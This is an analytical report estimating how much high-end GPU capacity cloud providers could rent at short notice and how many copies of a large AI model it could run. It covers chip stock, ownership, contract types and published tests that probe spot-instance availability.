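# Spare high-end GPU capacity in the cloud and how many copies of a large AI model it could run

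## What counts as spare capacity and what counts as a copy

Large AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and cloud companies rent many of those chips to other firms. Claims that millions of copies of one AI system could work at the same time depend on how many more chips someone could get at short notice, since every copy needs a share of a physical machine and other people already hold many of the suitable machines.

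"Spare" and "copy" can each mean more than one thing. A spare chip might be one that nobody has rented, one that is rented but idle, or a busy one that a higher bidder could take over. A copy might be a whole group of chips with a model loaded on it, or one of the many streams of work that the group runs at once. Estimates based on the same number of chips can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on which meanings are used.

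### The chips, and why a large model needs several

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but this parallelism also suits AI models, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), a study commissioned by Amazon's cloud business, treats GPUs as one type of "accelerator" and distinguishes building a model (training) from running a finished model to produce outputs (inference). Running more copies is inference, but chips that are busy with training are still relevant because the same GPU can usually do either job.

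"High-end GPU" means a data-centre AI chip from the leading generations. Nvidia's are Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200, B300 and GB300) and now Rubin. Rubin's first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Google rents out its own chip, the TPU. Because fleets mix several of these chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak computing power. This unit leaves out memory, which strongly affects how many copies fit.

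Each GPU has its own fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM. *What you pay for, before what it costs*, a price page from the cloud vendor VESSL AI, lists 80 gigabytes for an H100, 141 for an H200, 192 for a B200 and 288 for a B300. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have to be in that memory while it runs. Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, so the model does not fit on one H100.

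Operators also spread a model over several GPUs to make it faster. The GPUs can read their portions of the weights simultaneously, which shortens the wait for each token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step). In a simplified calculation, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, found that Llama 3 70B would produce text fastest on about 26 H100s, and GPT-4, based on a reported description of its design, on about 173. The calculation ignores cost and assumes unlimited network bandwidth, so these figures are not the number of chips the models need. The number of GPUs used for each copy is partly the operator's choice.

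The GPUs in a group have to exchange partial results many times for every token, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. Eight free GPUs in eight different cities therefore can't replace one free server. For H100 systems, Erdil puts the bandwidth available to each GPU at 450 gigabytes per second inside an eight-GPU server and 50 between servers. Because of this drop, the inference model in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) keeps the groups that exchange the most data within a single eight-GPU server where it can. The GB300 comes as a rack of 72 linked GPUs, which eases this limit but doesn't remove it.

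### How cloud companies sell GPU time

The sellers are hyperscalers (the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda). They sell GPU time on three kinds of terms. On-demand capacity is rented by the hour at a posted price, with no commitment. Spot capacity is unused stock that the provider may take back at short notice. Contract capacity is reserved for one customer for a fixed term, from a few months to five years.

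Most of the money is in the contracts. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a spring 2026 market report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes short-term rental as often just leftover capacity, although some providers, including Runpod and Lambda, make a business of it. The largest contracts are four- and five-year deals in which AI laboratories take clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more; 50 megawatts is about 24,000 GB300 GPUs. Providers negotiate these deals privately, so posted hourly offers cover only a small part of the market. An empty on-demand page means that the provider has nothing left to rent by the hour, but it doesn't show whether contract customers are using the GPUs they hold.

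Contract terms also decide who can use a free chip. One start-up in the Y Combinator programme needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting. The article also describes cloud providers moving to multi-year contracts with as much as 30% of the price up front. A provider may well have had 120 GPUs free somewhere that year, but a buyer with two months of work and no guarantor could not get them. A question about spare capacity "this week" depends on whether the buyer can get the GPUs.

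### Unsold, idle and displaceable capacity

Suppose a provider has 1,000 working GPUs. Customers have contracts for 950 of them and are currently using 600. That leaves 50 GPUs unsold and 350 under contract but idle.

Unsold capacity consists of working GPUs that a provider offers for rent and no customer holds. It is the easiest kind of spare capacity to obtain because the owner wants to rent it out. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes a recent case. In November 2026 the US government moved to stop Chinese firms from using restricted chips through data centres abroad. The head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said that this left providers across Asia with excess capacity, which they were trying to place with American buyers. He named no companies and gave no number of chips, so his account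 is evidence that unsold GPUs exist but not of how many there are. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*, citing CNBC, reports that the same rule also put thousands of B300 GPUs up for sale as hardware. Chips for sale count as unsold capacity only once somebody has installed them, powered them and offered them for rent.

Idle capacity consists of GPUs that a customer or owner holds but is not using at a given moment. Some of it comes from overprovisioning, which means holding more GPUs than average use requires to cover peaks, failures or a feared shortage. The Wall Street Journal found some companies signing for more than they needed as a hedge, and others that had bought for a surge in demand that never came. The provider cannot rent these GPUs to anyone else because it has already sold them, so only the holder can use them. The number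 of idle GPUs also changes from hour to hour. If 350 are idle at three in the morning and 80 at midday, a newcomer who needs them all day can count on 80 at most.

Idle GPUs can return to the market when their tenants sublet them. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts even during the spring shortage. By early December 2026, brokers were describing AI start-ups that had rented too much and were quietly looking for takers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. A GPU offered this way appears as sold in the provider's accounts and as available in the tenant's listing, so it should be counted only once. At one GPU contract event that autumn, 59% of those present were sellers and 23% were buyers, and some AI companies were trying to pass on leases they had already signed, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*,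 citing The Information. These percentages are shares of attendees, so they don't show how many GPUs each seller had, and they don't separate unsold capacity from idle capacity.

Displaceable capacity is made up of GPUs that are in use but could move to a new use because someone outbids the present user, the owner reassigns them, or a contract ends. In the example, these are some of the 600 busy GPUs. If contracts on 100 of them run out this month and a newcomer can outbid the present tenants, those 100 are displaceable within the month. Reassignment inside a company can be faster. Google cut the computing power of a team under Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, in favour of another project, and its co-founder Sergey Brin has sometimes bypassed the formal allocation process to move capacity to work he thinks important. In other cases, there is a notice period. NOWnews reports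 that SpaceX's computing contracts with Anthropic and Google let the customer cancel on 90 days' notice once an initial commitment has run out.

Displaceable capacity needs a separate total because using it stops somebody else's work. A thousand new copies on displaced GPUs would partly replace work that was already running, whereas on unsold GPUs they would be a net addition. The amount of displaceable capacity also depends heavily on who wants it. A laboratory that already controls a large fleet can reassign its own chips, but an outsider has to pay for chips or wait.

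"Utilisation" also has several meanings. The provider in the example could report 95% utilisation, meaning the share of its GPUs allocated to customers. Its customers, taken together, are at 63%, meaning the share of the GPUs they hold that are busy. An engineer might report a much lower figure for the same busy machines by measuring the arithmetic they perform as a share of the most they could perform. Erdil, for example, considers the case of an eight-GPU H100 server that runs Llama 3 70B at 15%. All eight GPUs are still in use at that figure, because the weights occupy their memory and much of the time goes on moving data. The server may have room for more streams of work, but that slack should be counted in the number of copies per GPU, and also counting it as spare GPUs would count it twice.

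### One instance, many copies

An instance is one set of model weights loaded on a group of GPUs. A copy, which sources often call an agent, is one stream of work by the model with its own context. The context is the text the model has taken in and produced so far in that stream. One instance can serve many copies at once.

One copy can serve many streams at once because the GPUs must read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and a single reading can serve every stream waiting for its next token. In Erdil's simplest case, with short texts and an undivided model on one GPU, a step takes as long as the slower of two tasks, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic. The reading time is the same for one stream as for fifty, while the arithmetic time grows with the number of streams. Until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, an extra stream barely slows the others.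 Reading the full 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory takes about 24 milliseconds, which allows some 40 steps a second. Each stream would therefore get about 40 tokens a second, whether the GPU served one stream or fifty.

Memory limits how many streams can share one copy of the weights. Each stream needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute its context, and the caches must fit in the memory the weights leave free. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* notes that larger batches can also make each user wait longer.

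Suppose a model needs eight GPUs and each instance serves 40 streams. A fleet of 1,000 GPUs then holds 125 instances and 5,000 copies. Counting each instance as one copy gives 125, which is too low by a factor of 40, and assuming one copy per GPU gives 1,000, which is too low by a factor of five. The figure of 40 is only an illustration. Erdil treats batches of up to 100 per GPU as realistic, but agents that work for hours on long documents need far larger caches than short chats do, so each instance can serve fewer streams.

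A copy in this sense is a stream that is producing or reading text. An agent that has paused for a person's reply or for a program to finish needs no computation, so a company may have more agents open than its GPUs could run at once. This definition counts streams of work and leaves open how many minds, if any, they would amount to. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, points out that GPU clusters interweave the computations behind many different chat responses, and that it is unclear what this would mean for counting minds if such computations could give rise to consciousness at all.

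### From GPUs to copies

With these terms fixed, the estimate is a product of four factors:

copies = GPUs in the fleet × share that is spare × share of the spare that can be assembled into usable groups × copies per GPU

The fleet is the number of working high-end GPUs in the pool being counted, which may be one provider, all the clouds or the whole world. The spare share is the fraction of the fleet that is unsold, idle or displaceable, with a separate figure for each. The assembly share is the fraction of those spare GPUs that are close enough together, with fast enough links, to hold the model. Copies per GPU is the number of streams one instance serves divided by the number of GPUs it occupies. In the example, this is 40 divided by 8, or 5.

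For the provider with 1,000 GPUs, the unsold share is 5%, or 50 GPUs. If these are grouped together, they make six complete servers of eight, with two GPUs left over, so the assembly share is 96% and they can run 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.96 × 5 = 240 copies. If the same 50 are scattered one to a server, the assembly share for this model is zero and they can run no copies. If only 160 of the 350 idle GPUs make up whole free servers, they add 800 copies, less than half of the 1,750 that multiplying 350 by 5 would suggest. Those 800 are available only for as long as the GPUs' holders leave them idle and agree to give them up.

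The factors are linked. A larger model needs a larger group of GPUs, which lowers the number of copies per GPU and makes it harder to find enough free GPUs side by side. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors were twice its true value, the final count would be 16 times its true value.

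## Counting the GPUs and finding which are for rent

The first factor in the estimate is the number of working high-end GPUs, for which nobody publishes an official count. Chip makers report revenue and occasionally shipment totals. Cloud companies report what they spend on buildings and equipment, but rarely how many GPUs they run. The fullest public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that works out chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put total sales of AI chips up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. A new customer could have rented only a far smaller number at short notice, and the evidence for that number is much weaker.

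### The installed stock

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so most of the estimate depends on its accounts. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for computing products and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. The count depends heavily on that price. Nvidia reported $111 billion of computing revenue for the nine months to October 2025. If all of that had come from GB200s, Nvidia would have sold 3.4 million GPUs at $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, or 2.6 million at $42,000, the top.

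Nvidia has released one pair of totals that can be used to check the method. Figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, imply that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding sales to China. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.) Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, which is fairly close for a method that relies on reported prices. Because a Blackwell GPU counts for more than one H100-equivalent, the Blackwell shortfall outweighs the Hopper excess, and Nvidia's true total may be somewhat higher than the model's.

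The evidence for other makers is thinner. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI infers Google's spending from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and divides it by a price estimated from production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI uses outside analysts' counts. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, which holds these estimates, most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the middle value to 1.5 times it. If the whole stock were that uncertain, the 20 million could be anywhere from 13 to 30 million. The total is probably better known than that, since errors about separate chips partly offset each other, but an error about Nvidia's prices would affect most of the stock at once.

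Chips are also counted as sold before they are working. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation then takes more weeks or months. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it; by late 2025 that had fallen to weeks. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million assumes a delay of one quarter, so it equals everything sold by the end of September 2025. A delay of two quarters would give about 12 million. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent sales make up so much of the stock that retirements hardly change it.

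Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total sold to about 53 million by the end of the year. If chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, about 42 million would be in operation by then.

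These 2026 totals are extrapolations, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that growth is slowing, though it isn't statistically significant. If sales only doubled in 2026, the total sold would be about 46 million. Broadcom's TPU shipments partly support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If total sales followed the extrapolated trend, that would be about 22% of the quarter's worldwide sales, close to TPUs' share of the stock at the end of 2025, which was nearly 20%.

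A count of all AI chips includes many that would be a poor choice for running a large model. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a table of quarterly estimates, the entries for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 2.25 million chips but only 1.36 million H100-equivalents. H100s and H200s made up 35% of the chips and 58% of the computing power, while 250,000 older Amazon chips together had the computing power of 48,000 H100s. A more useful minimum is about 9 million fairly capable chips, not counting any of Google's or AMD's. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Amazon had probably shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year, each with about two-thirds of an H100's computing power.

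### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It calls all five hyperscalers, although Meta has no cloud business. Epoch AI bases much of the estimate on Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. The hyperscalers' share of all AI computing power is larger than that because Google and Amazon also have chips they designed themselves. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

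The same analysis gives Chinese companies just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. A separate estimate, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, uses customs records to work out where chips end up, whoever owns them. By this estimate, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

Other owners hold the remaining quarter or so, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them. Neoclouds are probably the most important group. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Owners outside this group include companies that buy chips for their own work, scientific laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for computing investments that governments outside the United States support. Sovereign projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies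 seem to own most of these projects, and some of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the 15% to a neocloud total would count some chips twice.

Ownership doesn't show who uses a chip. A hyperscaler may rent its chips out, give them to its own AI laboratory, or use them in products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't say which of these uses takes the most chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, but that half includes the capacity used to run Gemini, Google's own model, for business customers. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about evenly between advanced AI models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

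The newest estimates by user come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, and describe the end of 2025:

| Developer | Capacity in use, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
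| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle values add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for 3.5 million. That is 22% of 16 million, or 30% if only 12 million chips were running, which agrees with the 20–30% range in Epoch AI's May analysis.

The OpenAI estimate has the best support, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and a reported cloud bill of $16 billion for the year gives a broadly similar number. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because they depend on how each parent company divides its chips.

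Epoch AI has not yet published estimates by user for the end of 2026. In its May analysis, it cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 or 6 gigawatts by then, and suggests that this would give them about four times the computing power they had a year earlier. Their combined total would grow from 2.9 million H100-equivalents to nearly 12 million. That would raise their share from 18% to about 28% of the extrapolated stock, and they would rent almost all of that capacity.

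### Why most rented GPUs never reach the open market

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Cloud companies own most of the chips but can't rent them to other customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long-term contracts, so it keeps the chips for several years.

The largest of these contracts, four- and five-year deals for 50 megawatts or more, are called offtakes. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would equal 19 offtakes of 100 megawatts, each enough for about 48,000 GB300s. SemiAnalysis reports that offtakes make up a very large share of all neocloud rental. An offtake gives the AI laboratory a lot of capacity at once and a say in the cluster's design. The neocloud can rent out a whole site through one negotiation and borrow against the contract for its full term.

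Sometimes a hyperscaler rents the cluster from the neocloud and provides it to the laboratory. The neocloud can then borrow on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. This makes capacity harder to count, because both companies may describe the same GPUs as part of what they offer.

Customers rent much of the remaining capacity on contracts of three months to about three years. SemiAnalysis finds that most rental business is on terms of at least six months, and that most large neoclouds prefer a year or more. The laboratories have also started using these contracts to rent extra clusters while new sites are under construction. They are renewing their older H100 and H200 contracts too, so those GPUs stay with the same tenants. Customers often book new machines before they are running. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that all the capacity due to open before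 August or September was already booked.

A large data centre can change users without passing through the open market. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and had been running xAI's own work.

The remaining segment is short-term rental, which SemiAnalysis defines as on-demand capacity, spot capacity and contracts of less than three months. There appears to be no published figure for its share of the market. SemiAnalysis says only that contracts account for most GPU rental by value, so short-term rental must be less than half. Its share of rented GPUs is probably lower than its share of spending, since an hour of GPU time usually costs more without a commitment. Short-term rental could be anywhere from 1% to perhaps 30% or 40% of rented GPUs.

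### What the public data leave out

Estimating spare capacity requires each provider's count of GPUs by model and contract type, including how many no customer holds. Cloud companies don't publish these figures. Several public datasets contain related information, but none provides these counts.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, maintains the broadest survey of what clouds offer. Its software queries the public interfaces of seven providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and records which GPU models each "availability zone" lists. A zone is the smallest location a customer can choose, and contains one or more data centres. The OECD then puts each zone in a tier according to the best GPU on its list, so a zone with eight H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. The OECD acknowledges that these interfaces show which GPU models are on offer but not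 how many GPUs the providers have.

The top tier is also wider than this report's definition of a high-end GPU. It includes the A100 and the L40S, a less powerful data-centre card, as well as the B300. The survey still omits CoreWeave and Oracle, although the OECD plans to add them. It is useful for finding countries where no major cloud offers suitable chips, but it can't show how large the fleet is or what share of it is spare.

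Researchers can also count data centers using satellite images and permits. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had covered 86 sites this way, with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. Those sources can show how much power a site has and when it opened, but little about how its owner has divided the machines among tenants. Lists of named clusters cover a smaller share. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a venture capital firm's publishing arm, counts 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs in the clusters it tracks, about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

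### Narrowing the stock to short-term rental

Estimating the short-term segment from the installed stock takes two guesses. The first is how much of the stock cloud companies rent out, which the ownership shares limit somewhat. If those shares apply to the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, Google had about 4 million, half of them in its cloud division. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had about 5.5 million between them, and the mixed group of other owners, without xAI, had a little over 3 million. Suppose that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rented out 70% of their chips and the mixed group two-thirds. With the 2 million in Google's cloud division, the rented total is about 8 million. Lower or higher assumptions give roughly 6 to 10 million. Meta adds nothing to the total, and the calculation leaves out China's clouds.

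OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million of these, which leaves about 5 million for every other customer. That is an overestimate, because hyperscalers use some of this capacity to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks this could take up to 5% of the world's operating capacity, or 800,000 H100-equivalents.

The other guess is the share of those 5 million in short-term rental. The table uses 10%, with a range of 3% to 20%, and no published data support one value in that range over another. The result is half a million H100-equivalents, about 3% of the operating stock, but it could be anywhere from 100,000 to 1.4 million. For the end of 2026, the table uses the extrapolated stock, the same shares and the forecast growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. In this calculation, the short-term rental segment grows more slowly than the stock because the two laboratories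 take a larger part of the rented GPUs.

The last row includes GPUs that short-term customers are already using. The unsold part can shrink to almost nothing. In early 2026, for example, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rental was sold out for every type of GPU.

| Step | End of 2025 | End of 2026, if trends held | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China | 7 million chips (by October) | no matching figure | Measured: Nvidia's own count, rounded |
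| All AI chips sold, in H100-equivalents | 20 million | 53 million | Estimated from revenue and prices; 2026 extrapolated |
| In operation | 16 million (12 million with a longer delay) | 42 million | Estimated from sales and installation times |
| Rented out by cloud companies | 8 million (6–10 million) | 21 million (16–26 million) | Guessed, within limits set by ownership |
| Used by OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 12 million | Estimated for 2025; forecast for 2026 |
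| Left for all other customers | 5 million | 9 million | Guessed: the rented total less the two laboratories |
| In short-term rental, occupied or free | 0.5 million (0.1–1.4 million) | 0.9 million (0.1–2.9 million) | Guessed: 10% of the row above (3–20%) |

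## Testing whether GPUs can be rented now

The half a million H100-equivalents in short-term rental at the end of 2025 include GPUs that customers were already using. The most direct way to find out how many are free is to try to rent some. Researchers have done this for years, usually on the spot market, to learn whether cheap GPUs that the provider may take back are reliable enough for training and running models. Their tests are good evidence about small numbers of GPUs, but nobody seems to have published a test with thousands.

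### How an availability test works

A customer requests one type of machine in one zone. (Cloud companies call the machine an "instance", which is unrelated to an instance of a model.) The provider checks whether it has enough free capacity of that type, then either refuses or starts preparing the machine. A tester repeats the request at fixed intervals in every zone of interest and records each success and refusal. On the spot market, the tester also records withdrawals, when the provider takes back a machine it has already supplied. The customer gets 30 seconds to two minutes' notice.

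A tester who keeps each rented machine until the provider takes it back learns how long the rental lasts, but has to pay for all that time. Shutting the machine down immediately costs much less but shows only that one was available. Researchers call the first kind of record a preemption trace and the second an availability trace. *Exploiting Spot Instances for Time-Critical Cloud Workloads Using Optimal Randomized Strategies* (2026) uses both.

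Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Ding-Dong Ditch*, made the test cheaper still by cancelling each request after the provider had accepted it but before the machine started, so they paid almost nothing for the machines. Every three minutes they sent 10 requests at once for each type of machine. Over several day-long rounds, they sent 336,033 requests to AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Microsoft's Azure. They also kept real machines running for comparison. At AWS, the number of accepted requests equalled the number of machines still running 77% of the time. It was lower 22% of the time and higher less than 1% of the time.

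Kim and colleagues say the gap arises because, in a shortage, new requests start to fail before existing customers lose their machines. They therefore treat the number of accepted requests as a lower bound on capacity. That lower number is also more useful to a newcomer, because machines that other customers already hold aren't available.

### Refusals caused by quotas

A provider can refuse a request even when it has GPUs free. One possible reason is that the account has used up its quota, which limits how much a customer can rent and is usually set separately for each region (a group of nearby zones). Google Cloud defines a quota as the most a customer can have if the GPUs are available, so having enough quota doesn't guarantee getting them.

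The error code usually shows which problem occurred. The codes below come from AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues*, which covers on-demand requests, and from Google Cloud help pages.

| Cause of the refusal | AWS code | Google Cloud code | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account has reached its quota | InstanceLimitExceeded | QUOTA_EXCEEDED | No result |
| Not enough free capacity | InsufficientInstanceCapacity | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED | Unavailable |
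| Provider doesn't support that configuration there | Unsupported | configuration_availability | No result |

Some quotas make a test fail even when GPUs are available. AWS sets spot quotas for each account in each region, and the default is zero for at least one family of AI machines. Google Cloud has quotas for the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 only for committed use and spot-type machines, not the standard quota that covers ordinary on-demand machines. An ordinary on-demand request for a B200 will therefore fail however many B200s Google has, although a spot request might succeed.

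The codes aren't perfectly reliable either. Google offers machines with one, two or four H100s only through certain methods of sale. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* advises customers who get a capacity error for one of these machines to check that they used a supported method. A tester who skips this check could mistake an invalid request for a shortage.

### What the published tests found

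*SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analysed several earlier traces of spot GPUs, including a three-week trace of 16 machines, each with a V100 (an older Nvidia chip), in three AWS zones. For 33.1% of that time, no zone in the region had a spot GPU available. Mao and colleagues attribute such gaps to a lack of capacity or to quota problems without separating the two, so capacity may have been short for less of the time.

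They also found that withdrawals came in clusters. After AWS withdrew one machine in a zone, at least one more withdrawal followed within five minutes in 83–97% of cases. Withdrawals in different regions had little connection. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,635 later withdrawals. They explain that machines of one type in one zone come from a shared pool, so a shortage affects all of them. A user with sixteen spot GPUs in one zone may therefore lose them all at about the same time. Mao and colleagues found that extending the search from one zone to several regions raised availability from 68.2% to 99.2% for V100s and from 29.9% to 95.8% for A100s, the generation before the H100.

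Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkyNomad*, ran a similar test with H100s. Every 10 minutes for 14 days, they tried to get 16 machines with one H100 each in each of 13 Google Cloud zones. The test cost about $9,000. At almost any time, at least one zone had some spot capacity, but availability varied greatly between zones. One Asian zone had GPUs 95% of the time but cost four times as much as the cheapest zone. A zone in the western United States had hardly any, and one in the east had them at night but not during the day. Another Asian zone had plenty in the first half of the test and none in the second.

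In *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less to rent. They counted the available spot GPUs of each type every hour from 13 to 18 March 2026 in us-west-2, an AWS region in the US. H100s were available 28.64% of the time (about 41 hours), and they could never get a B200. Mid-range GPUs, such as the L40S and A10G, were often available when the high-end ones weren't. The researchers ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a mix of mid-range GPUs, so these chips can run some copies, but the estimate includes only high-end GPUs.

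The *SkyNomad* and *ShuntServe* results are compatible, because a buyer can nearly always find a GPU somewhere even when most places have none. Suppose each of 13 zones had H100s 28.64% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one zone had some would be 1 − 0.7136¹³, or about 99%, but on average fewer than four zones would have any at a given moment. If each of those supplied all 16 machines, the total would be about 60 GPUs, spread over distant cities. Zones in the same region aren't independent, so the 99% is probably a little too high.

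Li and colleagues' test could also detect at most 208 GPUs, because it was limited to 16 machines in each of 13 zones. A zone with 16 free H100s would have given the same result as a zone with 16,000. The finding that some location nearly always had capacity is useful to someone with one small job that can move around the world, which is what *SkyNomad* was designed for. It is only weak evidence of whether someone could have rented 16,000 H100s at once. A buyer who wants to run many copies of a model can spread them across buildings, because each copy needs only its own group of linked GPUs, but all the groups have to be free at the same time.

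### Raising the size of the request

Testing whether larger numbers are available means requesting more GPUs until the provider refuses. A few published attempts show that the size of a request affects whether it can be filled, even well below 16,000 GPUs. The experiments in *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) needed 256 GPUs of the newest generation, eight to a machine. The researchers couldn't get that many on any cloud and had to use V100s, which were by then three generations old.

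AWS publishes a "spot placement score", which rates how likely a spot request of a given size is to succeed. *KubePACS* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested the score by requesting 50 machines at once in four AWS regions over 24 hours. AWS supplied nearly all 50 when the machine type had a high score for a request of that size, but often fewer than 10 when the score was high only for a request of one machine. *KubePACS* covers cloud machines in general. The drop in availability for larger requests is probably steeper for GPUs, because *SpotLake* (2022) found that the score fell faster with request size for machines with GPUs and other accelerators than for general-purpose ones.

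Suppose a tester wants to know how many eight-GPU H100 servers are free in one zone. The tester requests one server, releases it, requests two, and keeps doubling. A request for 32 succeeds, but a request for 64 fails with a capacity error. The tester then tries sizes in between and finds that 40 succeeds and 41 fails. The largest number of servers available in a single request is therefore 40, or 320 GPUs.

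The zone may still have more free servers. AWS advises customers who can't get 15 machines in one request to try three requests for five or 15 requests for one, which suggests that smaller requests can succeed after a large one fails. The tester therefore requests more servers one at a time, keeping the first 40 so that they can't be counted twice. If 11 more requests succeed before the first refusal, the zone had at least 51 free servers, or 408 GPUs.

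A model that fits on one server can run on all 51. If the model needs several servers with fast links between them, the 40 servers in the example would count as linked only if the tester had asked for machines placed close together. AWS offers this as a "cluster placement group" and warns that such requests can fail for lack of capacity.

Either number is a lower bound on what the provider has. If the tester's quota runs out at 64 servers, the true number could be 65 or 6,500. The result also applies only to the moment of the test. AWS suggests waiting a few minutes after a refusal because capacity changes so often. When Mao and colleagues tested one region at different times of the week, they could get a spot machine 91–100% of the time in some periods and 45–46% in others. To estimate a total for many zones, the tester has to test all of them at once and hold every machine until the last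 zone has refused. Adding up each zone's best result over a day could overstate the total by combining GPUs that are free at different times, such as night in America and night in Asia.

The main obstacle to a single large test is getting permission to rent enough GPUs, rather than the cost. Li and colleagues spent about $9,000 on 2,016 rounds of requests, or about $4.50 a round. At the same cost per GPU, one round a thousand times larger, with 16,000 GPUs requested in each zone, would cost about $4,500, or somewhat more if a larger share of the requests succeeded. But the tester would need a quota of 208,000 H100s, and a provider has little reason to grant that to somebody who plans to give them back after a minute.

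### When the count is too low or too high

A provider can have GPUs available that it won't rent to the customer running the test. Google Cloud keeps separate pools of capacity for different terms of sale, so it may refuse a spot request while it still has GPUs for customers on other terms. A provider may also have new machines that are idle until the customer that reserved them under contract starts using them, and a spot request wouldn't reveal them. A large customer negotiating directly with the provider might get some of this capacity, so a test from an ordinary account can seriously understate what such a customer could rent.

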